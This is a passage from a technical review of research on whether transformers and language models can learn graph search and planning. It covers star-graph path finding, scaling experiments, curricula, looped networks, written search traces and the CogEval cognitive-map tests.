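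The encoder-decoder result matters most for the dispute. The encoder reads the graph without a causal mask, and the decoder is trained with ordinary teacher forcing to write the path one token at a time. This model succeeded in only a few runs, but those runs show that teacher forcing doesn't make the task unlearnable. The encoder-only network was far more reliable, but it has no causal mask and trains with a random selection of the path's vertices hidden, so it differs from a language model in both architecture and objective.

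### A GPT-style network learns small stars

As of 2024, no GPT-style network had learned the shuffled task from scratch with ordinary teacher forcing. In 2025, Frydenlund trained networks with eight layers and vectors of only 64 numbers. He placed the question before the graph, generated new graphs throughout training, and used no more vertex numbers than the graph needed. Standard training still failed, even on stars with nine vertices, so overfitting to a fixed set of graphs can't fully explain the failure.

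Several separate changes then made small stars learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the path tokens that teacher forcing supplies
- training the network to rank all the remaining vertices of the path, with the nearest first
- choosing the goal from anywhere on the arm during training
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars

Frydenlund argues that each change breaks the hard prediction into smaller ones. In the two-branch graph, the network needs one backward lookup to find 2 if the goal is 3, two if the goal is 4, and so on up to seven if the goal is 9. It learns the lookup from the easy cases and only has to repeat it for the harder ones. Hiding path tokens works similarly. If the network has to predict 8 without seeing 2 to 7, the shortest method is to look one step back from the goal. Predicting 7 with 2 to 6 hidden takes two steps.

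Changing the goals or the arm lengths leaves the copying shortcut fully available, yet the network learns the first step, so the shortcut can't be the decisive obstacle. The arm-length result also helps explain why Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network succeeded despite causal masking and next-token training, since its training trees contained paths of many lengths.

The explanation is partly fitted to the results. One family of trees also supplies smaller subproblems, yet training on it almost always failed. Frydenlund suggests that these trees taught the network to spread its probability evenly over several branches, which is the mistake that training should correct. That is plausible, but he did not test it. He also says he can't explain why the smaller subproblems should be necessary.

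In another experiment, the network had to list the first and last vertices of each arm in pairs before writing the path. It learned to list the right vertices and even to sort them, but it usually couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching requires no choice between arms, because each first vertex leads to exactly one end. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reassembling the arms from shuffled edges, not planning. On a star, however, the search requires only tracing the right arm, so his distinction casts more doubt on conclusions about planning in stories than on conclusions about path finding.

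All of these methods stopped working as the number or length of the arms increased. Frydenlund tested up to five arms and up to 15 vertices per arm, and stopped at the sizes where runs began to fail.

### Predicting the path in other orders

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, came to the task through a different problem. A model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" may be unable to answer "What is the capital of France?" They argue that next-token training teaches a model to predict later tokens from earlier ones but not the reverse. To fix this, they hide a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and train the network to recover them from the rest.

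On stars where a random choice is right half the time, this method solved 100% of cases, compared with 50% for next-token training. Adding reversed copies of the training sequences gave 49%. Bachmann and Nagarajan succeeded with backward paths, but they reversed only the path and had the network write it backwards in the test as well. If Kitouni and colleagues reversed whole sequences, as their description implies, the path came before the edge list, and the network had to predict the path before seeing the graph.

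The 100% result alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the objective, because Kitouni and colleagues also used a different architecture for random masking. They report that using that architecture for all objectives gave consistent results. Frydenlund's 2024 results show that the objective isn't enough on its own. He trained two networks with nearly the same kind of random masking, one that processed the graph and the path together and one that had a separate encoder for the graph. With paired goals and three arms, the first succeeded in 45% of runs and the second in 9%.

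### Architecture, objective or examples?

A transformer can represent a solution even with a causal mask. Frydenlund showed this by writing a program for the task in RASP, a language whose programs can each be turned into a transformer. But the mask makes learning harder. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm in forward order but interleaved the arms, a GPT-style network learned small stars with standard training. In a fully shuffled list, an edge may come before or after the one it connects to, and a masked network needs a different rule for each case.

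Next-token training can learn the first step on small star graphs when the examples include shorter paths, so the objective alone doesn't cause the failure. It fails when the examples always place the goal at the end of an arm of fixed length, shuffle the edges completely and leave only one token that can't be copied. Bachmann and Nagarajan were right that teacher forcing wastes most of the supervision in such examples. Their evidence doesn't support the broader claim that it prevents a network from learning to plan, and their paper lists possible exceptions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks, which memorised one large star graph in their weights, learned the first step without any supervision from the rest of the path.

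Researchers have not yet explained why the first step is so hard to learn from its own label when the graph is in the prompt. Frydenlund suggested that the correct first step depends too heavily on one token, the goal, and that transformers learn such functions poorly, but he found little support for this. Xu and colleagues' networks also had to output only the first vertex, and they too failed on star graphs that their depth should have allowed them to solve.

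## What happens as graphs and models grow

The search network in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* takes graphs with at most 41 edges as input, far smaller than the reasoning problems the task stands for. Saparov and colleagues tested whether the success carries over to larger graphs and whether larger networks learn the task more easily.

### Two scaling experiments

In the first experiment, every network had eight layers and a hidden dimension of 16, and only the maximum size of the graphs changed. For each size, the team trained 14 networks with different random starting weights on 236 million balanced graphs each. The share of networks that learned the task, defined as reaching 99.5% accuracy on the training data, fell towards zero as the graphs grew.

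Even among the networks that learned, the best test loss rose faster and faster with graph size. Some of this rise may be unavoidable. Each training label comes from a randomly chosen correct path, so even a perfect network can't always predict it. If the test labels are chosen the same way, larger graphs with more alternative paths have a higher minimum loss.

In the second experiment, the graphs had at most 31 vertices and the team widened the networks. Larger networks needed fewer examples to reach a plateau at a loss near 1, but there was no clear relation between their size and the number of examples they needed to leave the plateau and learn the task. Guessing among two or three candidates gives a loss of about 1, so on the plateau the networks may have been outputting a neighbour of the start without identifying which one leads to the goal.

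The team repeated both experiments with a design closer to that of current language models, using causal masking, learned token vectors and rotary position encoding, and found the same pattern. Small networks that read the graph as sentences also had more trouble as the graph grew, and having them write out the search did not remove the difficulty.

### When larger graphs are easier

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, found that a larger graph can also help. Each of their four-layer networks stores one fixed directed graph in its weights. Given two vertices in the prompt, the network answers whether a path leads from the first to the second. It trains on every ordered pair of vertices except a small test set. They ran each experiment with ten random starts.

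Some of the graphs are k-dimensional grids, in which each vertex has k coordinates and each edge raises one of them by 1. A vertex v is reachable from u exactly when each of v's coordinates is at least as large as u's, so a network that has learned the coordinates can tell whether v is reachable without searching. The other graphs consist of separate chains of equal length.

| Graph | What changed | Test accuracy |
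|---|---|---|
| Grid, 2 dimensions | 50 to 800 vertices | near 100% throughout |
| Grid, 5 dimensions | wider network | little change |
| Grid, 5 dimensions | 100 to 400 vertices | rose towards 100% |
| 10 chains | 50, 100, then 200 or more vertices | about 60%, 80%, then near 100% |
| 10 chains, 100 vertices | wider network | no improvement |
| 100 vertices | 1 or 5 chains, then 10 to 20 | near 100%, then falling |

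By Roy and Saparov's own definition, separate chains have a simple arrangement in a few dimensions, although they attribute the trouble with chains to the lack of one. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, the vertices of the first chain can have the coordinates (1,4), (2,5) and (3,6), and those of the second (4,1), (5,2) and (6,3). Between any two vertices from different chains, one coordinate rises and the other falls, so the rule correctly finds no path. The same method works for any number of chains.

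The number of connected pairs is a better explanation. Ten chains of five vertices contain 100 such pairs, ten chains of ten contain 450, and ten chains of 20 contain 1,900. A two-dimensional grid with 100 vertices has 2,925. Larger graphs give the network many more examples of the same structure. In the experiments of Saparov and colleagues, each graph is new, so a larger one makes the problem harder without adding examples.

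At least two thirds of the test pairs have no path (five sixths, according to the paper's pseudocode), so a network that always answers "no" would score between 67% and 83%. The networks with the lower scores in the table, which were trained on the smaller sets of chains, may therefore have learned almost nothing about unseen pairs.

### Does this rule out scale as a solution?

Saparov and colleagues infer from their two experiments that larger transformers will not learn robust search through standard training. Their evidence is stronger than a failure on ordinary text would be, because the networks had an effectively unlimited supply of new examples designed so that known shortcuts would fail. The same difficulty also appeared in several versions of the task and the network.

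However, the networks were very small, with one attention head per layer, and the second experiment enlarged them only by making them wider. The team trained them all with the Sophia optimiser at a learning rate of 0.00001. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, so using the same rate for every width can hide the benefit of larger networks.

Eight layers can cover 128 edges if each merges paths as much as possible, and a puzzle with a lookahead of 128 needs at least 257 vertices. This weakens the objection that the number of layers was fixed. Extra layers could still help, because trained networks merge paths less than they could, but the experiments did not test whether they do.

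The training budget was also fixed. Each network in the scaling runs was trained on 236 million examples, in batches of 256 because of limited memory, while the network that mastered 41-vertex graphs was trained on 883 million, in batches of 1,024. A network that failed in the scaling runs might have learned with more training. The results also varied greatly with the starting weights, so even if all 14 networks fail, the true success rate could be as high as 19%, at the 95% confidence level.

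Frydenlund found the same difficulty with larger star graphs. He cautions against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general, because some of the difficulty may come from the artificial setup. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might learn to search. They also suggest curricula and looped transformers as alternatives, both of which researchers have since tested.

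### Raising the lookahead in stages

In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, a follow-up from Saparov's laboratory, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) tested a curriculum, meaning training ordered from easy to hard. They fine-tuned pretrained language models to name the next step of a proof without writing any intermediate steps. The proofs are graphs written as sentences, with invented words such as "zorbi" for the vertices.

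Training starts with short lookaheads. When the model gets 98% of recent examples right, the maximum lookahead rises by a fixed step, and the new stage draws evenly from all lookaheads up to that maximum. The set of invented words also grows, staying just large enough for two branches of the current length. For lookahead 8, the two-branch graph would have 17 vertices, with 18 words to choose from.

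The table shows how much training computation Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, needed to reach 98% accuracy on new puzzles, in thousands of PFLOPs (one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations).

| Longest lookahead | Raised in steps of 8 | Full range from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 66.5 | 82.8 |
| 128 | 81.8 | 186 |
| 256 | 259 | not reached |

At lookahead 256, the model without a curriculum stalled at about 45% accuracy, no better than choosing at random between two branches. Its training data included short lookaheads, as did that of Saparov and colleagues' networks, so at this length easy cases alone are not enough and their order matters. The curriculum's steps must also be small. With steps of 64, training stalled at lookahead 128, and with steps of 32, at 192. With steps of 1 it did not stall, but after 300,000 PFLOPs it had reached only 145, while training with steps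 of 8 or 16 had reached 256.

The comparison with the earlier limit of 20 is not exact, because the hardest puzzles here have only two branches. When the researchers allowed three or four branches and a correspondingly larger vocabulary, the model reached lookaheads of 72 and 64, compared with 128 for two branches on the same budget. The 98% rule also makes the results look slightly better than they are, because a model still passes if it guesses between two branches on the longest 4% of lookaheads and gets everything else right.

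Qwen3-0.6B has far fewer than 256 layers, so it cannot solve these puzzles by tracing a single chain one edge per layer. It may merge paths, grow several chains at once or rely on some regularity in the generated graphs. Huang and colleagues did not examine the model's internals to find out which method it uses.

### Does the curriculum have a ceiling?

Progress slowed as training went on. Huang and colleagues fitted the longest lookahead reached, L, to the computation used, C, with the formula

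L = L_max · (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵏ))

where L_max is a ceiling, and C₀ and k determine how quickly the curve approaches it. They compared four sizes of Pythia, a family of models that all trained on the same text:

| Weights | Lookahead after 1 million PFLOPs | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9 | no fit, stuck at 9 |
| 410 million | 44 | 51 |
| 1.4 billion | 58 | 82 |
| 2.8 billion | 94 | 235 |

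Larger models clearly do better in these runs, which qualifies the earlier finding. But all of the runs used the curriculum, so they do not show that size helps under standard training. Other factors also matter, since the fitted ceiling for Qwen3-0.6B is 324, four times that of the larger Pythia-1.4B.

Some of these ceilings are more certain than others. Pythia-1.4B reached 75 steps, close to its fitted limit of 82, and its last five steps used about 42% of a budget of 5 million PFLOPs. A curve with a ceiling, fitted to the first 70% of the model's progress, predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.68 steps, compared with 16.14 for a power law, which has no ceiling. For Qwen3-0.6B the errors were 17.08 and 23.88, a much smaller advantage for the curve with a ceiling. Pythia-2.8B had reached only 133 steps of its fitted limit of 235, so its ceiling is largely an extrapolation.

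Pretraining helped considerably. With 1.5 million PFLOPs, Pythia-1.4B reached lookahead 63 from its pretrained weights but only 23 from random ones. Qwen3-0.6B reached lookahead 35 from random weights, but with about 117 times the computation the pretrained model needed. Its fitted ceiling was also lower, at 120 instead of 324. The small networks of Saparov and colleagues all started from random weights, so their results may understate what fine-tuning can achieve.

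The gains partly carried over to other tasks. On 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B scored higher after the curriculum than after equally long training without one, and eight of these differences were statistically significant. The largest gain was 14.3 percentage points, on a test of deduction from written rules. On NLGraph, a benchmark of graph problems in plain language, the model trained with the curriculum scored 43.7% and the other 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each score comes from a single training run.

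There is some theoretical support for training in stages. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer trained on a suitable curriculum learns their two-layer method for depth-first search if its first layer is fixed in advance. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an agent trained on trees of depth one and two can search deeper ones, although this agent discovers the tree as it moves instead of reading it from a prompt.

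### Running the same layers more often

In theory, the number of loops a looped transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size, as in the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal and a similar theorem in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). Trained looped transformers may need more loops than that.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a looped transformer block with under a million weights. A mask let each vertex attend only to its neighbours, so information moved at most one edge per loop. Accuracy stayed at chance until the number of loops matched the distance, then jumped to nearly perfect, even for distances longer than those in training. Transformers with a fixed number of layers failed at almost all of these longer distances.

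The looped network worked reliably only with a gate that makes each loop keep most of the previous state. Without the gate, accuracy on longer distances varied between 62% and 76% depending on the starting weights. In another version, the network set its own number of loops, but that number hardly rose for harder graphs, and accuracy fell to chance from eight edges on. Chen's main model avoids this problem because the user sets the number of loops.

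The block that Yang and colleagues trained has no such mask, and its reach triples with each loop. They prove that it finds every connection in a graph if the number of loops T is small enough to avoid false links and also satisfies

T > log₃( ln[ s(1 + τ)/(1 − τ) ] / (−ln ρ) )

Here, s is the number of vertices in the largest connected piece, and τ is the score above which the output counts as a connection. ρ is a number below 1 that is closer to 1 when information spreads more slowly through the graph. With τ = 0.5, the formula gives 3 loops for a chain of 4 vertices, 6 for 16 and 14 for 1,000. Larger graphs therefore need few extra loops, but the upper limit on T still applies. In experiments on random graphs with 128 vertices, training with four loops instead of two widened the range of loop counts that worked.

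Recurrent networks have also solved much larger mazes. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million weights that repeatedly refines its answer and learns from about 1,000 examples. On 30×30 mazes, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports scores of 94.5% for this model and 94.2% for a simpler version. Both are the best results from repeated checks on the test set, so they are somewhat optimistic. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), recurrent networks kept correcting their answers to grid puzzles over 16 steps, while an ordinary transformer stayed at more than 30 wrong squares.

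*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) reports scores of 98.9% to 99.9% for even smaller networks, with 9,000 to 128,000 weights, on mazes with a single shortest path of 100 to 140 squares. These averages leave out the training runs that did not get past 40% on a validation set.

Maze scores also depend on the rule for choosing among equally short paths. A maze in the more common test set can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ such paths. The original training code rotated and reflected each maze together with its solution, but a rotated path can break the rule used to choose the test answers. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 11.7% of mazes when trained with these inconsistent labels and 84.6% when trained only on the unrotated mazes.

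These results don't show that recurrence solves the problem Saparov and colleagues described. A grid maze shows which squares are neighbours, so the network doesn't have to assemble the graph from a shuffled list of edges, which Frydenlund found to be the hardest part of the star-graph task. Training also gives the maze network the correct answer for every square, whereas the search networks get only one correct vertex per graph.

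## Writing the search out step by step

Networks that merge sets or loop their layers have to finish a search before they answer. A network can also write out the search one vertex at a time, as pretrained language models do when they reason in text. Each forward pass then has to produce only the next move, and the moves already written serve as memory.

### One move per pass

Take again the small example from Saparov and colleagues, with the edges 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start 8 and the goal 6. A network that answers in a single pass has to look two steps ahead to choose 3 over 4. A depth-first search may begin with either. If it turns to 4 first, it goes like this:

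| Written so far | Unvisited children of the last vertex | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| 8 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 4 1 | none | 4 (going back) |
| 8 4 1 4 | none | 8 (going back) |
| 8 4 1 4 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 4 1 4 8 3 | 6 | 6 (the goal) |

To write each row, the network needs to look at most one edge ahead. It can find the edges that leave the current vertex in the prompt, and the text it has already written shows which vertices it has visited and which one it came from. Writing out the search takes six passes through the network instead of one. The theorems that limit networks of fixed depth don't rule out this method, because they cover only chains of thought whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length.

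### Few layers, but still hard on larger graphs

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the network receives the edge list and the vertices visited so far, and has to predict the next vertex of a depth-first search. The traces leave out the moves back, so after 8 4 1, the right answer is 3, a child of 8. In one pass, the network has to find the most recently visited vertex that still has an unvisited child, and output that child. The backtrack distance is the number of vertices it has to go back past, which is 2 here. Long backtrack distances are rare in random graphs, so the researchers generated every distance equally often, as they had done with lookaheads.

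A three-layer network learned this task at every graph size the team tried, so the number of layers does not have to grow with the graph. Learning still became harder as the graphs grew. With graphs limited to 35 vertices, larger networks learned from fewer examples than smaller ones, but each example took more computation, and in total they needed many more arithmetic operations.

A seven-layer network learned to backtrack over longer distances when the team inserted random amounts of padding between the visited vertices. Padding doesn't help with larger graphs, because the training data in the scaling experiments already contained all backtrack distances in equal numbers.

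The second test uses selection-inference, which Creswell and colleagues introduced for prompting language models. It splits each move into two passes and lists the visited edges instead of the visited vertices. In the small graph, after 8→4 and 4→1, the network first selects 8, a visited vertex with an unvisited child. With 8 added to the input, it then infers 3, an unvisited child of 8. The network can select any visited vertex with an unvisited child, so it doesn't have to follow depth-first order.

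Four-layer networks again had more trouble as the graphs grew, and at 45 vertices larger networks did not learn more easily. The networks selected well but inferred poorly on large graphs, which is odd because a vertex qualifies for selection only if it has an unvisited child to infer. Saparov and colleagues don't explain the difference. To infer a child, a network must identify it, but it may be able to select a vertex by counting, since a vertex that starts more edges in the graph than in the list of visited edges probably has an unvisited child.

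Backtracking is also slow to learn on small trees. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) trained a four-layer network on written traversals of random 20-vertex trees, using 50,000 depth-first and 50,000 breadth-first traces. Accuracy stayed low for many more rounds of training on the depth-first traces than on the breadth-first ones, although the tree fully determines both. The paper attributes the difficulty to deciding at each parent whether to continue with another child or return.

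### Two heads for one move

To study how large a network must be to choose a single move, Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer's size by multiplying the number of heads, the length of the vectors, and the number of bits per entry. This product is roughly the amount of information one layer can deliver to one position.

With one layer, this amount has to grow in proportion to the number of edges, even when only one edge leaves the current vertex and the network just has to output the vertex at its end. Before the first layer, the token at the end of an edge holds no information about where the edge starts, so the last position can't pick out the right token and has to collect something about the ends of all the edges. The proof recasts this as a message from Alice to Bob. Alice knows M yes-or-no facts and Bob wants one, but Alice doesn't know which, so she has to send all M. Since a graph with N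 vertices can have on the order of N² edges, a single layer must be able to deliver on the order of N² bits.

With two layers, an amount proportional to N log N is enough. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the token at its end, and copies each vertex in the written trace to the one after it. The second layer has two heads:

- The forward head finds the edges that leave the current vertex and gives the vertex at the end of each a score of c₁. It also subtracts c₁ from a vertex for every time that vertex occurs in the trace, so visited children drop out.
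- The backtracking head looks at the moves into and out of the current vertex. It adds c₂ to the vertex that a move came from and subtracts c₂ from the vertex that a move went to. Children that the search has visited and left cancel out, and only the parent keeps a score.

Because c₁ is larger than c₂, the network goes back only when no unvisited child remains. In the small graph, after 8 4 1 4, the current vertex is 4. Its only child, 1, already occurs in the trace, so the forward head gives 1 no net score. The backtracking head adds c₂ to 8 for the first arrival at 4. It also adds c₂ to 1 for the second arrival, but subtracts it again for the move from 4 to 1. Vertex 8 therefore has the highest score, and the search goes back to it.

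The two-layer network can't be much smaller, because it has to keep track of which vertices the search has visited. There are 2ᴺ possible sets of visited vertices, so telling them apart takes N bits.

The gap between one layer and two is this wide only on dense graphs. On a tree, which has N − 1 edges, the lower bound for one layer is no higher than what the two-layer network uses. The comparison also covers only how much a layer can deliver to one position, not the size of the weight matrices, which have on the order of N² entries in both kinds of network.

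Another construction, in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026), also needs two layers but divides the work differently. The first layer determines whether the current vertex has an unvisited neighbour. In the second layer, one head finds that neighbour and another finds the parent. The number of written steps grows in proportion to the number of vertices plus edges. Traversing a whole tree takes 2(n − 1) steps because the search crosses every edge twice, so the two-branch graph takes 32. A similar network with a single head runs Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm in n − 1 written steps.

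### Looking ahead before each move

Networks with more layers can save moves by inspecting the graph before they commit to a branch. For every k ≥ 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a k-layer network that checks whether any unvisited child lies within 2ᵏ⁻³ edges of the goal. If so, it moves to the first such child, and otherwise it follows the ordinary depth-first rule. Counted from the current vertex, it can see

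L = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

edges ahead. This gives 2 edges with three layers, 3 with four, 5 with five and 9 with six.

In the two-branch graph, vertex 2 is seven edges from the goal. A six-layer network can search that far, so it moves straight to 2 and reaches the goal in eight moves. A five-layer network checks only four edges beyond each child, so it doesn't find the goal from vertex 1. If the vertex numbers are random, it takes the wrong branch half the time and then needs 24 moves in total. The sixth layer saves eight moves on average.

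The check gives only a yes or no for each child. The first child that passes may not be on a shortest path, and on some graphs the goal stays out of range for most of the search. Ma and Sojoudi therefore claim that deeper networks can look further ahead, but not that they are guaranteed to search faster in the worst case.

### What the learning proof assumes

Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find the two-layer method, but their proof fixes in advance the first layer and the parts of the second layer that determine what its heads write. Training adjusts only four tables that determine where those heads attend.

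The paper calls its training data a curriculum, but every example uses the same star-shaped graph with different vertex numbers, rather than progressing from easy to hard. A chain of three edges leads to a hub, which has edges to several leaves. The search can't reach the goal vertex, so the correct trace visits every leaf in turn and then backtracks from the hub. Because all numberings are equally likely, each table keeps only two distinct values, one on the diagonal and one everywhere else, as in Ye and colleagues' analysis of connectivity. Eight numbers are therefore enough to describe the whole training process.

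The result also depends on the starting weights. In two of the tables, the diagonal entries have to start slightly above the others. If all entries start equal, the result depends on how one defines the slope of a function at a corner, and under one convention the backtracking head never switches on.

Under these conditions, the trained network follows the depth-first rule on every directed graph with N vertices, including graphs with loops, although it trained on only one shape. Ma and Sojoudi tested this with 16 vertices and a hub with eight leaves. They used 64,325 steps from searches on 300 random graphs, of which 39,715 required a move forward and the rest a move back. The network learned to choose correctly in all of them. It took about 500 times as long to learn the cases where the current vertex also has an edge back to its parent, so that both heads give the parent a score.

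This doesn't contradict the difficulty that Saparov and colleagues found. In the theorem, the error on an N-vertex graph falls almost in inverse proportion to training time, but it is multiplied by a constant that depends on N in an unspecified way. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much longer training takes on larger graphs, which is what Saparov and colleagues measured. Their networks also learned every layer from random weights, whereas the proof fixes the first layer. That is probably the mildest of the proof's assumptions, since the tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues learned the same copying step by itself.

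The traces differ as well. Ma and Sojoudi's traces include the moves back, so the next vertex is always a child or the parent of the current one. Saparov and colleagues' traces omit these moves, so the network has to jump to a child of a vertex it may have visited long before. Training their three-layer network on traces that include the moves back could show how much of the difficulty comes from the jump.

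### Proofs for trees

On a tree, one layer is enough to find the path from the root to the goal if the network first writes that path backward, from the goal to the root. In a 2025 proof, Yang and colleagues show how two heads learn to divide this work. Each edge enters the network as a single vector that holds both parent and child, so the network doesn't have to join them. While the network writes the path backward, the first head looks up the current vertex among the children and writes its parent. The second head tracks the direction with a marker, which it changes when the path reaches the root. The first head then copies the written path in reverse.

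On the two-branch graph with goal 9, this takes 16 written steps, eight up and eight down. The deeper network of Brinkmann and colleagues makes the same climb inside its layers. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual method of reducing error step by step, finds this solution when all weights start at zero. Training used only perfect binary trees of one depth, but the learned solution also works on trees of other shapes. In their simulations, the error also fell to zero on 1,024 random trees whose vertices had up to three children.

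*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, by the same four authors, no longer supplies the path. An agent moves through a tree it can't see. At each vertex, it observes only whether it is at an inner vertex, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can go up to the parent or down to one of k children, and it gets a reward only for reaching the goal. The episode ends if it repeats an action at the same vertex.

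The agent again needs two heads. One identifies the actions already tried at the current vertex and suppresses them, while the other detects a wrong leaf and favours going up. Training starts on trees of depth one, where the goal is always a child of the root. There the agent learns to leave wrong leaves and avoid repeating actions, but it never needs to leave an inner vertex after trying all of its children. It usually fails at this step on deeper trees. For trees of depth l with k children per inner vertex, its success rate is at most on the order of 1/kˡ⁻¹, or about 1 in 27 for three children and depth four.

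Further training on trees of depth two corrects this, and the proof then guarantees success on deeper trees up to a chosen maximum depth. In simulations with three children per vertex, agents trained in these two stages also searched trees of depth three and four. When some branches are more likely than others to contain the goal, and later rewards count for less, the best strategy is to search the most likely branches first, and simulated agents learned to do this. This task is easier than the one Saparov and colleagues set, because the agent has no edge list to read and chooses among a few actions instead of all vertices.

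### Training on records of a search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues trained models on written searches in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024), two years before the reinforcement-learning proof. They used the game Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With six pairs of numbers and four operations for each, there are 24 possible first moves. The player may not find out until the end that the first move was wrong.

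Twelve simple search strategies produced 500,000 searches, written out as text with their dead ends and the moves back. Only 57% of these searches reached the target. A model with 250 million weights, trained from scratch on these texts, solved 51.27% of new problems. The same model trained only on the 500,000 correct solutions solved 25.73%. A search counts as correct if the solution occurs anywhere in it, so the first model could try many candidates in one answer. The comparison shows that the model learned to use those extra attempts, but it doesn't show that the model chose better at each step.

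The states the model visited overlapped most with those of one depth-first strategy, but the overlap score was 0.57 out of 1, so the model did not simply copy any of the twelve strategies. After further training that favoured correct answers, models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the twelve strategies had solved.

Around the same time, Lehnert and colleagues trained Searchformer on traces of A\*, an algorithm that always continues from the vertex with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. Gandhi and colleagues write that this work aimed to imitate one algorithm closely and make it more efficient, while they wanted their own model to find new strategies.

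Later work looked for better traces. In *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), researchers gave a model trained on such searches the first steps of a correct solution as a hint. The model could continue from these steps even though it had never seen such beginnings in training, so the hints could be used to generate better training examples. The researchers warned that training directly on these examples might change the weights so much that the model searched worse.

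Long traces also take more computation to produce. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared ways of searching in Countdown and found none that gave both the shortest and the most accurate traces. Breadth-first searches that keep only a few candidates have short traces but miss more solutions. The paper also found that a model trained on shortened traces did no worse than one trained on full traces, and concluded that it had learned to do part of the search without writing it down. In theory, Ma and Sojoudi's deeper networks can also replace written steps, because their extra layers check several edges ahead that a two-layer network would have to visit in writing.

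## How pretrained language models navigate graphs described in text

Researchers trained the small networks on the same puzzles they tested them with. A pretrained language model, by contrast, learned mostly from ordinary text and receives the graph in the prompt, for example as a description of rooms joined by doors.

### Rats, rooms and doors

The psychologist Edward Tolman let rats explore a maze without any reward. When he later placed a reward in it, they quickly found the shortest route there. They had evidently learned the layout without reinforcement, and Tolman called what they had learned a cognitive map. In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues turned later versions of such experiments into text prompts in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*.

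In the simplest prompt, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 50. The model has to say which room to enter from the lobby. Further prompts then change part of the world:

- Room 5 turns out to hold 100 dollars, so the right choice becomes room 1.
- Room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, which also makes room 1 the right choice.
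- A new door in the lobby leads to room 7, and from there directly to room 6. This is a shortcut.
- A new route leads through rooms 7 and 8 to room 6, while the usual door to the money is blocked. This is a detour.

The shortcut question is less clear than the others. It is only about which room leads to the most money, and room 2 still leads to the same 50 dollars.

The team used six graphs: the one above, a tree with seven vertices, a longer version of the two lines with 12 vertices and some randomness in the transitions, and three community graphs, in which dense clusters of vertices have only a few links between them. The vertices could be rooms, people or objects. The prompts were based on human experiments that used images or videos, so the puzzles were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The team ran each prompt 30 times on the OpenAI models and once on the others, at three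 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The model, the graph, the type of question and the type of vertex all made a significant difference, but temperature did not.

The table gives mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the nine models.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
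| Goal two steps away | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Most valuable route | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Reward moved | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Connections changed | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

In the six-room world, guessing between rooms 1 and 2 is right half the time, so scores near 0.5 are weak evidence of planning.

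The models did worst on the community graphs. They could list the connected pairs of rooms correctly, but when they planned routes, they invented connections, took needlessly long routes or went in loops. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans contained an invented connection. When the goal lay one cluster away, GPT-4 never found the shortest path in 30 attempts at temperature 0, and at higher temperatures it succeeded at most 10% of the time.

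Graph size alone didn't explain the failures, since the models did better on the 12-vertex lines than on the 7-vertex tree. Momennejad and colleagues point out that the prompts for the simple graphs list whole routes, so the model only has to retrieve one and adjust a step. The prompts for the community graphs give single connections, which the model must join itself. The team concluded that the models of 2023 did not understand cognitive maps, but the experiments measured only answers, and a model may have a map and fail to use it. Prompting for written reasoning also changed some results a great deal. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 1.00 on the shortcut question with such a prompt, while an older OpenAI model, davinci-003, fell from 0.49 to 0.09.

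### Training a model to write out the map

A model that doesn't form a usable map by itself can be trained to write one. *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on grids described in text. Each prompt gives the grid's size, start, goal and obstacles, and exactly one route is possible. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on 50,000 grids of up to 10×10 cells and tested it on 3,000 grids of up to 20×20.

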